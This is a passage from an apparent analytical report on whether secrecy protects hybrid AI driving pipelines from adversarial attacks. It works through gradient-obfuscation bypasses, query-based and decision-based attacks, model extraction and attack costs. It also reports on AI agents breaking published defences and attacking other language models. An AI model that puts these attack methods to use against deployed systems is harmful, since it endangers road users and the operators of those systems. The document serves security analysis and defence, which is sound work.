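KataGo has since moved to larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not test, so the win rates they report may not apply to the current program. They mention that another group's network, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, was more robust but still misjudged some ring positions. *Search-contempt* (2025) proposes a different search method for self-play training and suggests that it could make programs less prone to these attacks. Its main reported gain is in playing strength, up to 70 rating points in chess. That gain is not evidence of robustness,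 because KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to these attacks.

Attack methods may also become less resource-intensive. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which does not need to train an adversary before searching for situations that a trained system handles badly. A defender could also use such a method to find weaknesses, which was the resource-intensive part of the nine-round defence.

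### The effects of search and secrecy on an attack

More search makes an attack harder even if the attacker knows everything about the program. It lowers the success rate of an already trained attack and increases the computation needed to train a new one, because each practice game takes longer. When Tseng and colleagues trained the separate adversary against the nine-round version, going from 256 to 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times the computation.

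However, the defender has to run the additional search on every move, while the attacker trains only once. Raising KataGo's search from 4,096 to 10 million visits per move multiplied its computation by about 2,400 and reduced the original adversary's win rate from 97 to 72 per cent. The attacker also may not need to train against the full search. Three of the later adversaries trained against opponents using no more than 512 visits and still won between 27 and 56 per cent of games against opponents using 65,536.

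Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program can have its network evaluate as many positions as they like, even if the source code is secret. A company that only lets people play against its program online reveals only the moves. Wang and colleagues considered an attack that would learn to predict KataGo's replies from its games alone, but did not try it. A similar attack on simpler simulated tasks had needed tens of millions of time steps, and they expected Go to need more. A limit on the number of games might therefore make this kind of direct training impractical.

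Keeping a program secret doesn't help much if the attacker can train on a similar open program. The players who beat FineArt did not need its network, its code or millions of practice games, because they had already learned what to try from KataGo. Secrecy could have protected FineArt only against someone who had to discover the weakness on FineArt itself. The second premise therefore fails when a secret program has the same weakness as a public one. In this case, the shared weakness probably comes from a standard training method.

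### From the Go board to the road

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because robustness should be relatively easy to achieve there. The attacker has few legal moves, the whole board is visible, and the program trains against an opponent that is trying to win. They argue that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications.

Go suits the attacker in other ways. The adversary makes half the moves in a game that can last hundreds of turns, and a single large capture can decide the result. Someone attacking a self-driving car from the roadside has a few seconds and little control over what else happens. KataGo also has to keep playing, whereas a car can often brake when its planner finds no safe option.

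The ring and gift attacks worked only on boards of at least 11 by 11 lines, and some needed larger boards. On a small board, a search can cover much more of the possible play and depends less on the network. HyLEAP's search might also depend less on its network, because it chooses between only three changes of speed and looks a few steps ahead. But it also has to consider what each pedestrian might do, which makes the search much larger than it would be with the three actions alone.

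Search in Go also has the advantage of exact rules, so if KataGo's search finds that a move leads to a capture, the move does lead to one. A driving planner relies on a model of how people move, and a robot's planner relies on a model of how objects respond when pushed or gripped. Either model can be wrong. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, note that systems of this kind usually assume that their environment will not change after training. They found that simple modifications to the algorithm can improve performance considerably when the environment does change, even with little search, but the changes they studied were not deliberate attacks.

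KataGo also receives the true position of every stone, so the attacks on its play do not test the effect of sensor errors. A deeper search would not correct such errors.

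## What an attacker needs to know and how it can be found out

The players who beat the closed-source Go program FineArt knew almost nothing about its internals, and protesters who use traffic cones against robotaxis need to know even less about the cars. But the camouflage that made a parked car appear to be pulling out depended on detailed knowledge of one detector. The second premise, that the necessary knowledge is hard to get, may therefore be true of only some facts about a system.

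According to Müller and colleagues, a full white-box attack on a sequential pipeline would require stealing the network, its training data, the planner's model, and that model's inputs and outputs. They add that an evasion attack can succeed with less, because a surrogate can replace the real network. For entangled pipelines, they expect preparation to be much harder without the system's code, since the attacker cannot test the exchange between the modules on a copy.

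### Six kinds of knowledge

| Knowledge | What an attacker needs it for | How an attacker can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Calculating which small change to the input has the most effect | Downloading the public model the maker started from, stealing a copy, or using a surrogate instead |
| Training data | Training a good surrogate, or finding situations the network has rarely seen | Using public data sets or collecting similar images |
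| Planner thresholds and costs | Predicting how large an error must be to change the action | Reading source code or default settings, or watching how the system responds |
| Meaning of the intermediate output | Choosing an error that the planner will act on | Reading published message formats or intercepting messages |
| Order of the modules | Knowing what will process an error before it reaches the planner | Reading research papers and the code of open systems |
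| Runtime state | Timing the attack | Watching the system during the attack |

A manufacturer can try to hide its weights and thresholds, but the order of the modules is hard to keep secret because most driving systems detect, track, predict and plan in that order. The runtime state, such as the tracks in memory when a pedestrian reaches the kerb, doesn't exist until the car is on the road, so nobody can steal it beforehand. JackZebra dealt with this by filming the victim car and correcting its course.

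An attacker needs to know what a system's intermediate outputs mean. In HyLEAP, for example, the planner treats the network's estimates only as upper bounds. An attacker who had all the network's weights but did not know this would prepare the wrong attack.

The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge are too coarse to show such differences. For example, *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) defines "grey-box" broadly enough to cover both an attacker who knows only a network's architecture and one who also has all of its training data.

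*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu et al., 2018) describes the attacker in more detail. Its FAIL model specifies which input features the attacker knows (features), how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm (algorithms), how much of the training data the attacker has (instances), and which features the attacker can change (leverage). Researchers can then limit the attacker in one of these respects at a time and measure how much less effective the attack becomes.

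Somebody designing a coat to fool a pedestrian detector might know the network's architecture, have public street photographs but not the manufacturer's own, and control only the pixels that the coat covers. Each of these would fall under a separate heading in FAIL. But FAIL describes attacks on machine learning and has no separate heading for a planner. The planner's thresholds could count as part of the algorithm, but its runtime state does not fit well under any of the four headings.

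### Why a planner blocks the usual calculation

An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate its gradient, which shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. The attacker then changes all the pixels slightly in the most useful direction and repeats the calculation. To attack a whole pipeline this way, the attacker has to continue the calculation through the planner, using the chain rule to multiply the effect of the image on the network's output by the effect of that output on the planner's decision.

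With a rule-based planner, the second effect is often zero. In an invented example, the planner rounds a pedestrian's estimated arrival time to whole seconds before comparing it with the car's. The attacker can adjust one property of the pattern on her coat, *u*, which changes the estimated time *t*:

*t = 2 + 3u*

The attacker wants the rounded time to be 4 seconds instead of 2, so that the car appears to have time to go first. Raising *u* from 0 to 0.01 changes the estimate to 2.03 seconds, which still rounds to 2. The derivative of the rounding step is zero, and multiplying it by the estimate's derivative of 3 gives a gradient of zero, so the attacker can't use the gradient to decide how to change *u*.

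*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) shows how to get past such steps. The attacker calculates the output with the real rounding step, but calculates the gradient with a smooth function in its place. The simplest such function returns its input unchanged. Its derivative is 1, so the gradient becomes 1 × 3 = 3, and the attacker knows to increase *u*. Suppose each update changes *u* by 0.05 times this gradient times the number of seconds still missing.

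| Step | *u* | Estimated time | Rounded time | Seconds still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 2.9 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 3.35 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 3.8 | 4 | 0 |

The stand-in gives the wrong slope at every point, because the rounded time either stays flat or jumps. But the attacker needs only the overall trend, and the stand-in matches that, since the rounded time rises on average by one second for every second the estimate rises.

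Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine recently published defences relied on obstructing the gradient, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. *FenceBox* (2020) notes that processing steps without a usable gradient stop standard gradient attacks but not attacks that approximate the gradient. According to *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021), substituting a stand-in for the processing step breaks most defences that process an image before classifying it.

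Those defences change the image before it reaches the network, whereas a planner usually acts on the network's output. The same mathematics applies, but a good stand-in for a planner may be harder to find. Rounding is easy to approximate because its output generally rises with its input. A planner that must pass an obstacle on the left or right has no sensible option in between, and one that searches a tree may examine different branches after a tiny change in its input. An attacker could train a small network as a stand-in for the planner, but would need many examples of the planner's decisions.

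### Estimating the gradient from outputs alone

An attacker who can run the system but not look inside it can estimate the gradient from two outputs. If *f(u)* is the output at setting *u*, and *h* is a small step, then

*slope ≈ [f(u + h) − f(u − h)] / 2h*

In the rounding example, a step of 0.01 gives estimated times of 2.03 and 1.97 seconds. Both round to 2, so the estimated slope is zero. A step of 0.2 gives 2.6 and 1.4, which round to 3 and 1, so the estimated slope is (3 − 1) / 0.4 = 5. The trend's slope is 3, so the estimate is too high, but its sign is correct. The attacker has to choose a step large enough to cross one of the jumps, but doesn't need to know that the system rounds.

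A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so testing each one separately would take about 300,000 queries to estimate a single gradient. Attackers can instead change all the values at once in a random direction, measure how the output changes, and average the results over many directions.

The method can work even if the system returns only a decision. The attacker starts close to the point where the decision changes, tries random changes to the input, and scores each one +1 if it produces the decision the attacker wants and −1 if it does not. Averaging the changes, each multiplied by its score, gives an approximate gradient. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced an early attack based on decisions alone, and argued that such attacks need less knowledge than transfer attacks and suit real systems such as autonomous cars. An observer can see whether a car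 brakes, but these attacks need a great many observations, and a car provides them much more slowly than a web service does.

### The cost of not knowing one processing step

*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) provides the best measurements of how much ignorance of a system hinders an attacker. The researchers applied one fixed step, such as cropping, shrinking or compressing, to each image before it reached an image classifier. The attacker could send images and see only the predicted class. They compared attacks that ignored the step with attacks adapted to it, and measured how much each had to change the image to fool the classifier.

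The following figures are for the strongest of the attacks that only had to cause a wrong answer of any kind. A smaller number means a less visible change and a more effective attack.

| Step before the classifier | Attacker ignores the step | Attacker adapts to the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | n/a |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels across | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels by discarding pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
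| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels by blending neighbouring pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 16 brightness levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

An uninformed attacker wastes effort on changes that the step removes, which explains some of the figures almost exactly. The measure of change grows with the square root of the number of pixels changed, or in proportion to the width of a square image. If an attacker changes the whole of a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image when only 224 by 224 pixels survive, the change should therefore be 1,024 / 224 = 4.6 times as large as necessary. Multiplying 3.6 by 4.6 gives about 16.5, the measured figure. For cropping, the same calculation predicts an increase of 14 per cent, and Sitawarin and colleagues measured 8 to 16 per cent across their attacks.

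In the worst cases, ignoring the preprocessing step made the attack about seven times less effective. In the two cases Sitawarin and colleagues plotted, progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the uninformed attack never caught up. Knowing the step mattered more than the choice of attack, since even the weakest of their informed attacks outperformed all the uninformed ones. A known step can even help the attacker. With JPEG compression, the informed attack needed a smaller change to the image than it did against the classifier alone. Gao et al. (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, also found that attackers can exploit the step that shrinks the image, and demonstrated this on a commercial image-analysis service.

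### How many queries reveal the step

Sitawarin and colleagues then showed that an attacker can identify the preprocessing step by guessing and checking. The attacker first uses about 40 queries to find two almost identical images that the classifier puts in different classes. Even a slight change to these images will probably change how one of them is classified. For each possible step, the attacker then alters the images in a way that this step would cancel out. If the classifications stay the same over enough trials, the guess is probably right.

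They tested this on classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, with ten randomly chosen models in each experiment.

| What the attacker has to identify | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| A commonly used resizing method | 49 |
| Any central crop | 52 |
| Any JPEG quality from 50 to 100 | 70 |
| Any resizing to between 200 and 800 pixels | 632 |

The last figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 543. The attacker does this work once and can then use the result for any number of images.

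These results support the first premise for a very simple coupling, a fixed rule in front of a network. An attack that ignores the rule is much less effective. But the second premise fails for the same system, because anyone who can send it a few hundred images can discover the rule. The difference between 49 and 632 queries also shows that an unusual design helps by making the attacker check more possibilities, though in this case the number was still manageable.

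A planner's settings should be harder to discover than those of a resizing step, because there are usually many more of them and the planner's response depends on what has just happened. One isolated threshold would still be easy to find. Suppose a car stops if it would arrive at a crossing within a certain number of seconds of a pedestrian, and that number is between 0 and 10. Each clean test can halve the range, so seven tests are enough to find the threshold to within a tenth of a second. Ten thresholds would take 70 tests if the attacker could isolate each of them. In practice, several rules can cause the same braking, and random variation would force the attacker to repeat tests.

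Attackers may not need to know every setting. OpenPlanner chooses a path by adding up five weighted costs, but doubling all five weights would not change its choice, so only the four ratios between them matter. Tracker hijacking worked without knowledge of the exact thresholds for creating and deleting tracks.

### Preparing the attack on a stand-in

An attacker with a surrogate model can make most failed attempts on it instead of on the target system. In early work reviewed in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022), Papernot and colleagues attacked online prediction services run by Amazon and Google without inside knowledge of their models, using surrogates trained on the services' answers. An attacker can also start from a public network trained for the same task, which avoids most of the queries to the target.

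Some studies have made transfer attacks look easier than they are. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that earlier tests often fed the altered images straight into the target network, without the resizing and cropping that normally come first. Restoring those steps made the attacks less effective. When a target includes such steps, an attack has to still work after all of them.

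An attacker who doesn't know the target's pipeline can prepare the attack for several possible ones at once. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) proposes this for face recognition, averaging the attack's score over various methods of cropping and resizing the face so that the result doesn't depend on any one of them. An attacker could in principle do the same with several open-source planners. The parked-car camouflage gives some reason to expect this to work, as it caused hard braking at similar rates with two combinations of tracker and planner.

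The network can be harder for an attacker to replace with a substitute than the planner. The same camouflage had little effect on detectors for which it was not designed, whereas the ring attack on KataGo worked on several other Go programs once people adapted it. A weakness caused by a shared training method probably transfers better than one that depends on a particular set of weights. The second premise is therefore stronger for a manufacturer with an unusual detector than for one with an unusual planner, provided the attack depends on fine details of the image.

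### Copying the model through its answers

Model extraction gives the attacker a closer copy than an ordinary surrogate does. In an early demonstration in 2016, Tramèr and colleagues recovered fairly simple models from online services run by BigML and Amazon, using what *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) calls a relatively small number of calls. For neural networks, Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier attacks that needed between 1,000 and 10 million queries to recover a network with only about 1,000 parameters. Those attacks also required inputs and outputs of high numerical precision.

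Attackers can cheaply recover part of a large model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and others reported recovering the final layer of two of OpenAI's older language models for less than 20 dollars in query fees. This also revealed the width of the models' internal layers, which OpenAI had not published. The method used detailed numerical outputs that the service provided, and it did not recover the earlier layers.

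A planner makes this sort of extraction harder because it hides the network's numerical output. An observer sees only whether the car brakes or drives on, so each observation provides at most one bit of information. A hypothetical detector with 10 million 8-bit weights has 80 million bits to recover. If the weights followed no pattern, recovering them exactly would take at least 80 million braking decisions. An attacker could learn more per test by measuring how hard the car brakes, and can do a lot with an inexact copy. Even so, extracting a detector by watching traffic seems impractical.

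A hybrid pipeline that reveals only its final decision has a security advantage over a network that reports its confidence scores to anyone who queries it. The advantage comes from restricting what outsiders can see, so a network without a planner could have it too if its operator published only the final decision.

### Taking the computer apart

The planner hides the network's output only from people outside the car. In 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used physical access to the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot to extract program code and user data. Their work did not include an attack that fooled the driving system.

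Such access could be far more useful than thousands of queries to someone attacking a fleet. If every car of one type runs the same software, a single computer from a scrapped car may contain the weights and thresholds used in all of them. Software updates limit how long that knowledge stays accurate, and the attacker still has to interpret compiled code in which the thresholds may appear as unnamed numbers. But an attacker with a working copy could rehearse on the exact pipeline, which Müller and colleagues expected attackers of entangled systems to lack.

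Attackers can also learn about a system by breaking into the company's network. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argues that even when attackers can steal a model through careful queries, it is easier to hack the computer that stores it. He compares this to cryptography, where mathematicians look for weaknesses in ciphers but most intruders get in through the ordinary software around them.

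Secrecy therefore protects a privately owned car less than it protects a system that never leaves its operator's premises. Robotaxis fall in between, because private buyers can't order one but the vehicles stand unattended on public streets. A warehouse robot may be harder for an attacker to get access to than either.

### The price of a wrong guess

An attacker who cannot get a copy of the system has to learn about it by testing the running one. Not knowing the design is a bigger obstacle when each test takes more time or money. For example, a hypothetical online image service might charge a tenth of a cent per query, while each test on a moving car might take five minutes, including the time to return to the starting position.

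| Number of tests | Online service | Moving car |
|---|---|---|
| 49, to identify a common processing step | 5 cents | About 4 hours |
| 632, to identify any resizing method | 63 cents | About 53 hours |
| 10,000, for a complete attack | 10 dollars | About 35 days without a break |

The query counts come from image classifiers, so they are only a rough guide for attacks on cars. These would probably take more tests, because light, speed and traffic never repeat exactly. The attacker would also have to print or build something new for many of the tests, whereas a program can alter an image instantly.

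Some queries are also riskier for the attacker than others. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramer (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that counting queries is therefore a poor way to measure how hard an attack is. A query that a security system flags as harmful can lead to further checks, slower service or a suspended account. Existing decision-based attacks made so many flagged queries that they would probably fail against a system that reacts to them. The paper's new versions of these attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but often needed many more harmless ones.

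That exchange would not help much on the road, where harmless tests are slow as well. A bad test might make the car brake sharply for no visible reason, leading the passenger to report it and the operator to review the recording. The attacker may also get hurt. Among the systems considered here, ignorance is probably the greatest handicap with a car that the attacker can neither copy nor simulate, and the second premise is most convincing there. Attackers can avoid much of this difficulty by using a surrogate or a simulator, or by choosing an attack so simple that the first attempt works.

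### Attackers who leave the model alone

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues argued that there is plenty of evidence of people attacking machine learning systems with simple tactics, and that this is why companies have not prioritised defences against gradient attacks. Schneier gives the example of an intruder who swaps the labels for "stop sign" and "speed limit" in the software, instead of putting stickers on a stop sign to make the network misread it, as researchers have done. The network would still recognise the sign correctly, but the rest of the system would receive the wrong name for it.

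In a hybrid pipeline, those labels are part of the interface between the network and the planner. The intruder has to know what the labels mean but does not need the weights or the planner's thresholds. This resembles the false observations that Müller and colleagues described for HyLEAP.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2024) provides evidence on the other side, from a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Grosse and colleagues concluded that all the types of attack they considered could occur in practice, but that researchers often assume attackers have information that is seldom available to them. This supports the second premise more directly than anything in the BSI study. It also fits Apruzzese and colleagues' argument, since attackers who can't get the information have good reason to choose methods that don't require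 it.

Secrecy may therefore prevent the attacks that depend on the model but not reduce the others. But Schneier sees an advantage in attacking the model directly. The attacker uses the system as intended, by showing it an input, which is safer than breaking into a network and may be easier to repeat against many targets. Such attacks could become more common if conventional security improves.

### Whether skill is still scarce

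Müller and colleagues counted the need for skill, as well as knowledge, among the things that deter attackers. In 2022 that meant human skill, but researchers have since tested whether AI agents (language models that can run programs and act on the results) can do the work instead.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code of published defences against altered images and asked them to break each one. The benchmark included 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 tidied-up versions from a self-study course. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy by more than half.

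| Agent | Real research code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The last two rows come from the version that Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025, a few months after the first. More capable models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. Attempts in the earlier tests were cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

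Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and found a usable gradient for 22. It completed a simple attack on 13 of those 22 and a full attack on 11. When it got a defence running but found no gradient, the defence almost always contained a step with no obvious smooth stand-in. One attempt used a stand-in that returned the sum of the image's pixels, which is no help in fooling a classifier. Substituting a stand-in is easy for rounding, but doing so in unfamiliar code was still a serious obstacle for an AI agent in early 2025.

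Untidy and outdated code also hindered the agents. No agent in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old edition of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that edition. Giving them the research paper that described a defence did not help, and sometimes made their results worse. If the same applies to a manufacturer's system, a leaked description would help an attacker much less than leaked code.

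Other tests suggest that attacking agents can make up for some missing advance knowledge by trying repeatedly. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other language models that process outside text. The attackers succeeded in the first round in at most 1 per cent of contests, but in 7.9 to 16.8 per cent when they could see the responses and try again for up to 15 rounds. *AutoDojo* (2026) used automated attacks that adapt to the defence. On one agent, five of the ten defences it tested had almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive attacks got past four of those five.

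Agents have also begun to design attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they developed white-box algorithms for attacking language models. These algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones, but the agents did much worse without a library of earlier methods to build on.

Skill in conventional hacking matters more for stealing a design. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level security exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. AISI notes that each exercise tests particular skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion can require dozens of steps across several computers. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) cites another set of tests, CAIBench, as evidence that success on isolated tasks does not reliably predict success in a complete operation.

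None of these evaluations involved attacking a neural network through a planner. AutoAdvExBench gave the agents working code, so it measured what they could do with the knowledge once they had it, and its targets were image classifiers that were not part of a vehicle. AISI's exercises are more relevant to how an attacker might get that knowledge. An agent that can break into a manufacturer's computer network could take both the weights and the planner's settings, which would make the second premise much weaker for both parts. But an agent that has to learn from a real car still needs somebody to put an object in the road and wait for the car to arrive.

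## Arguments for and against keeping a design secret

Some facts about a hybrid pipeline are hard to discover, especially the weights of an unusual detector in a car that nobody outside the company can copy. But a secret that is hard to discover reduces attacks only while it protects the system. The BSI study's argument therefore needs a third premise, which Müller and colleagues do not state: secrets that are hard to discover give lasting protection. Cryptographers have debated this idea since the nineteenth century, and most reject it.

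### Why cryptographers stopped relying on hidden designs

By the 1880s armies were sending orders by telegraph and needed ciphers that many people in the field could use. Each additional user could be captured or bribed. Kerckhoffs set out six rules for such a cipher. One, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Another makes this possible by requiring that correspondents be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

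In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system". The computer scientist Steven Bellovin cites a former official of the US National Security Agency as saying that the agency's standard assumption was that the Kremlin received serial number 1 of any new device. A company that sells cars to the public has to assume something similar about its competitors and attackers.

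Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computer systems in 1975, when they included "open design" among their principles for protecting information. They also listed "work factor", which compares the work needed to get round a protection with the resources of a likely attacker. The BSI study's argument is about work factor, since it relies on attacks being too laborious for most people. The two principles are compatible if the work comes from a problem that stays hard after the design is published, but work that comes from a secret mostly disappears when the secret gets out.

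### Keys, weights and planner settings

Kerckhoffs's principle allows only certain kinds of secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against altered inputs, gives two conditions that a secret should generally meet. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

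For a product sold in large numbers, it also matters whether every copy contains the same secret.

| Secret | Can the maker replace it? | Does behaviour leak it? | Do all copies share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key | Yes, by generating another | Not with a sound cipher | No, each device can have its own |
| Network weights | Only by retraining and retesting | Slowly if outsiders see only decisions, faster if they see scores | Usually |
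| Planner thresholds | Quick to change, slow to retest for safety | Yes, if an attacker can isolate them | Usually |
| The way the modules interact | Only by redesigning the system | In part | Yes |

Planner thresholds resemble keys more than other parts of the design do, because they are just numbers in a file, but they can be much easier to find. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, all equally good, and a nearly correct guess is useless. An attacker who can isolate a planner's thresholds needs only a few tests to find each one, and an approximate value is often enough, since an attack designed for a time margin of 3.1 seconds at crossings will probably also work at 3.0.

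Network weights have far more possible values, and nobody can work them out from a few braking decisions. But if they leak, the manufacturer has to train a new network and repeat its safety tests, and the new network may have the same weakness, as KataGo did after retraining. New weights might work better against an attack designed for one detector, such as the parked-car camouflage.

A manufacturer could also give each car slightly different thresholds or weights so that one leak would not expose the whole fleet. It would then have to show that every variant was safe, and the variants would have to differ enough that an attack on one would not work on the others.

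### Spreading the cost of an attack over a fleet

When a fleet shares one design, the effort needed to develop an attack is a weaker deterrent because the cost is spread across many cars. Suppose an attack costs 500,000 euros to develop and works on 100,000 identical cars, or 5 euros per car. If secrecy doubles the development cost, the attacker pays 10 euros per car, which would hardly discourage anyone who could already afford the attack.

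The same doubling matters more in other circumstances. The following invented figures add 200 euros per car for printing a pattern and putting it in front of the car.

| Situation | Cost per target without secrecy | Cost per target with secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| One particular car | 500,200 euros | 1,000,200 euros |
| 100,000 identical cars | 205 euros | 210 euros |
| 50 cars before an update stops the attack | 10,200 euros | 20,200 euros |

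Secrecy therefore protects a one-off system, such as a robot built for a single warehouse, much better than it protects a fleet. For a fleet, a fast update is far more valuable than secrecy. Stopping the attack after 50 cars raises the attacker's cost per car about fiftyfold, while secrecy alone raises it by about 2 per cent. The update helps only if the manufacturer notices the attack and the update removes the weakness.

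The person who uses an attack may also not have developed it. If the developer publishes the pattern, everyone else pays only the 200 euros, however much the research cost. The protesters who put cones on robotaxis spent even less.

### When disclosure helps attackers more than defenders

Security experts often say that there is no security through obscurity, but a wartime slogan was "loose lips sink ships". The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain when each is right. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which summarises his 2004 article, the answer depends on how much attackers learn from disclosure that they would not otherwise have found out, and on how much disclosure helps defenders fix a weakness or alerts more of them to it. These two factors combine to give four cases, to which the table adds examples from driving systems.

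| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the order in which the modules run | Open source: a standard tracking method that outsiders can check |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the signs that make an operator suspect an attack | Information sharing: details of an attack that has just worked on several makes of car |

Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack on an unusual target. It is much less effective if attackers can probe the defences repeatedly and with little effort, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) describes the variable L in Swire's model, which represents how much an attacker learns from each attack. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, a message to the Full Disclosure security mailing list, Swire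 wrote that the number of attacks and communication among attackers "tilt heavily toward openness" in networked settings. He also agreed with the blogger Adam Shostack that L is often hard to estimate.

A car on a public road is hard to probe repeatedly, but someone with a working copy of its software can probe it much as they would a mass-market program. The third premise is therefore strongest when the operator controls every copy of the system.

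The defenders' side of Swire's model gives manufacturers a better argument for secrecy. Disclosure is most useful when many independent users have to protect themselves and nobody can reach them all privately. A manufacturer that can update every car remotely does not need to publish a weakness to distribute the repair, though it may still need outsiders to find the weakness.

Companies' decisions to keep their designs secret are not evidence that secrecy makes them safer. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely independent. A car maker, for example, has good commercial reasons to hide its planner even if publishing it would not help attackers.

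### Catching an attacker who has to probe

Secrecy can make attacks easier to detect as well as harder to carry out, because an attacker who doesn't know the design has to experiment, and experiments can attract attention. In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) starts from an imbalance in how security researchers usually set up the problem. They let attackers query the system as often as they like, but the system never queries the attackers.

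Pavlovic illustrates this with a game in which two players push against each other's borders. Players can see their opponent's next move only in areas at least partly surrounded by their own territory. A defender who withdraws into a round fortress has the shortest border to hold, but can't see the opponent's next moves and learns of an attack only when the border gives way. Defenders of a fortress must guard every gap, because an attacker needs only one. Once an attacker is inside, the advantage shifts to the defenders, because the intruder must hide every sign of the intrusion and they need to find only one.

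Someone testing patterns on passing cars would leave signs, such as several cars braking sharply at the same crossing. An attacker with a copy of the pipeline could test patterns on that instead, and would need to appear at the roadside only once.

Pavlovic also defends obscurity more directly. Modern cryptography assumes that attackers have limited computing power but will think of any method of attack that exists. He suggests that their ability to reason and to write programs is limited too, and that defenders might exploit this by making systems logically hard to understand. This is close to the BSI study's claim that attackers will struggle to work out how two modules interact. But Pavlovic proposes his idea as a research direction and does not show that anyone can build such a system. The attackers of KataGo did not have to understand how its modules interact, and AI agents are making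 some of the programming skill needed for attacks easier to obtain.

Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, studied which secrets help a defender notice an attack. They argue that a design can be good at delaying an attack but bad at detecting it and recovering, or the reverse. A spam filter that accepts only messages very similar to genuine ones is hard to fool. But an attacker who does fool it has learned what genuine messages look like, so the defender has trouble telling the attacker's messages from genuine ones. The paper proposes hiding which features of the input matter, so that messages that get past the filter still differ from genuine ones in ways the defender can detect.

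A driving system could use a similar secret, such as a check that makes a record whenever the car's laser scanner reports a solid object where the camera's detector finds nothing. If the check only records and never affects the driving, an attacker who tests patterns on the car learns nothing about it, so L in Swire's terms is close to zero. The manufacturer could also replace the check in an update, so it comes much closer than a planner threshold to meeting the conditions that Carlini and colleagues set. Someone who took the car's computer apart might still find the check, and it is useful only if people examine the records and act on them.

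### Why openness might make no difference

Hiding a design also hinders people who would have found its flaws and reported them. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* that, under ideal conditions, secrecy's harm to attackers and its harm to defenders cancel out exactly.

His argument uses a model from research on software reliability. Suppose each random test has a small chance ε of triggering a particular flaw. The chance that the flaw remains undetected after *t* tests is e^(−εt), so testers find the common flaws early and the rare ones remain. In a large program that has already had some testing, the model gives a density of about *k*/ε flaws for each value of ε, where *k* reflects the initial quality of the code. Adding up the chances that the next test triggers one of the remaining flaws gives

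*failure rate = ∫ ε × (k/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = k/t*

To make the program ten times as reliable, developers therefore have to test it for ten times as long.

Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature systems. The following invented example uses λ = 4, *k* = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing.

| Who can read the code | Testing, in equivalent hours with the code | Time an attacker needs to find a flaw |
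|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
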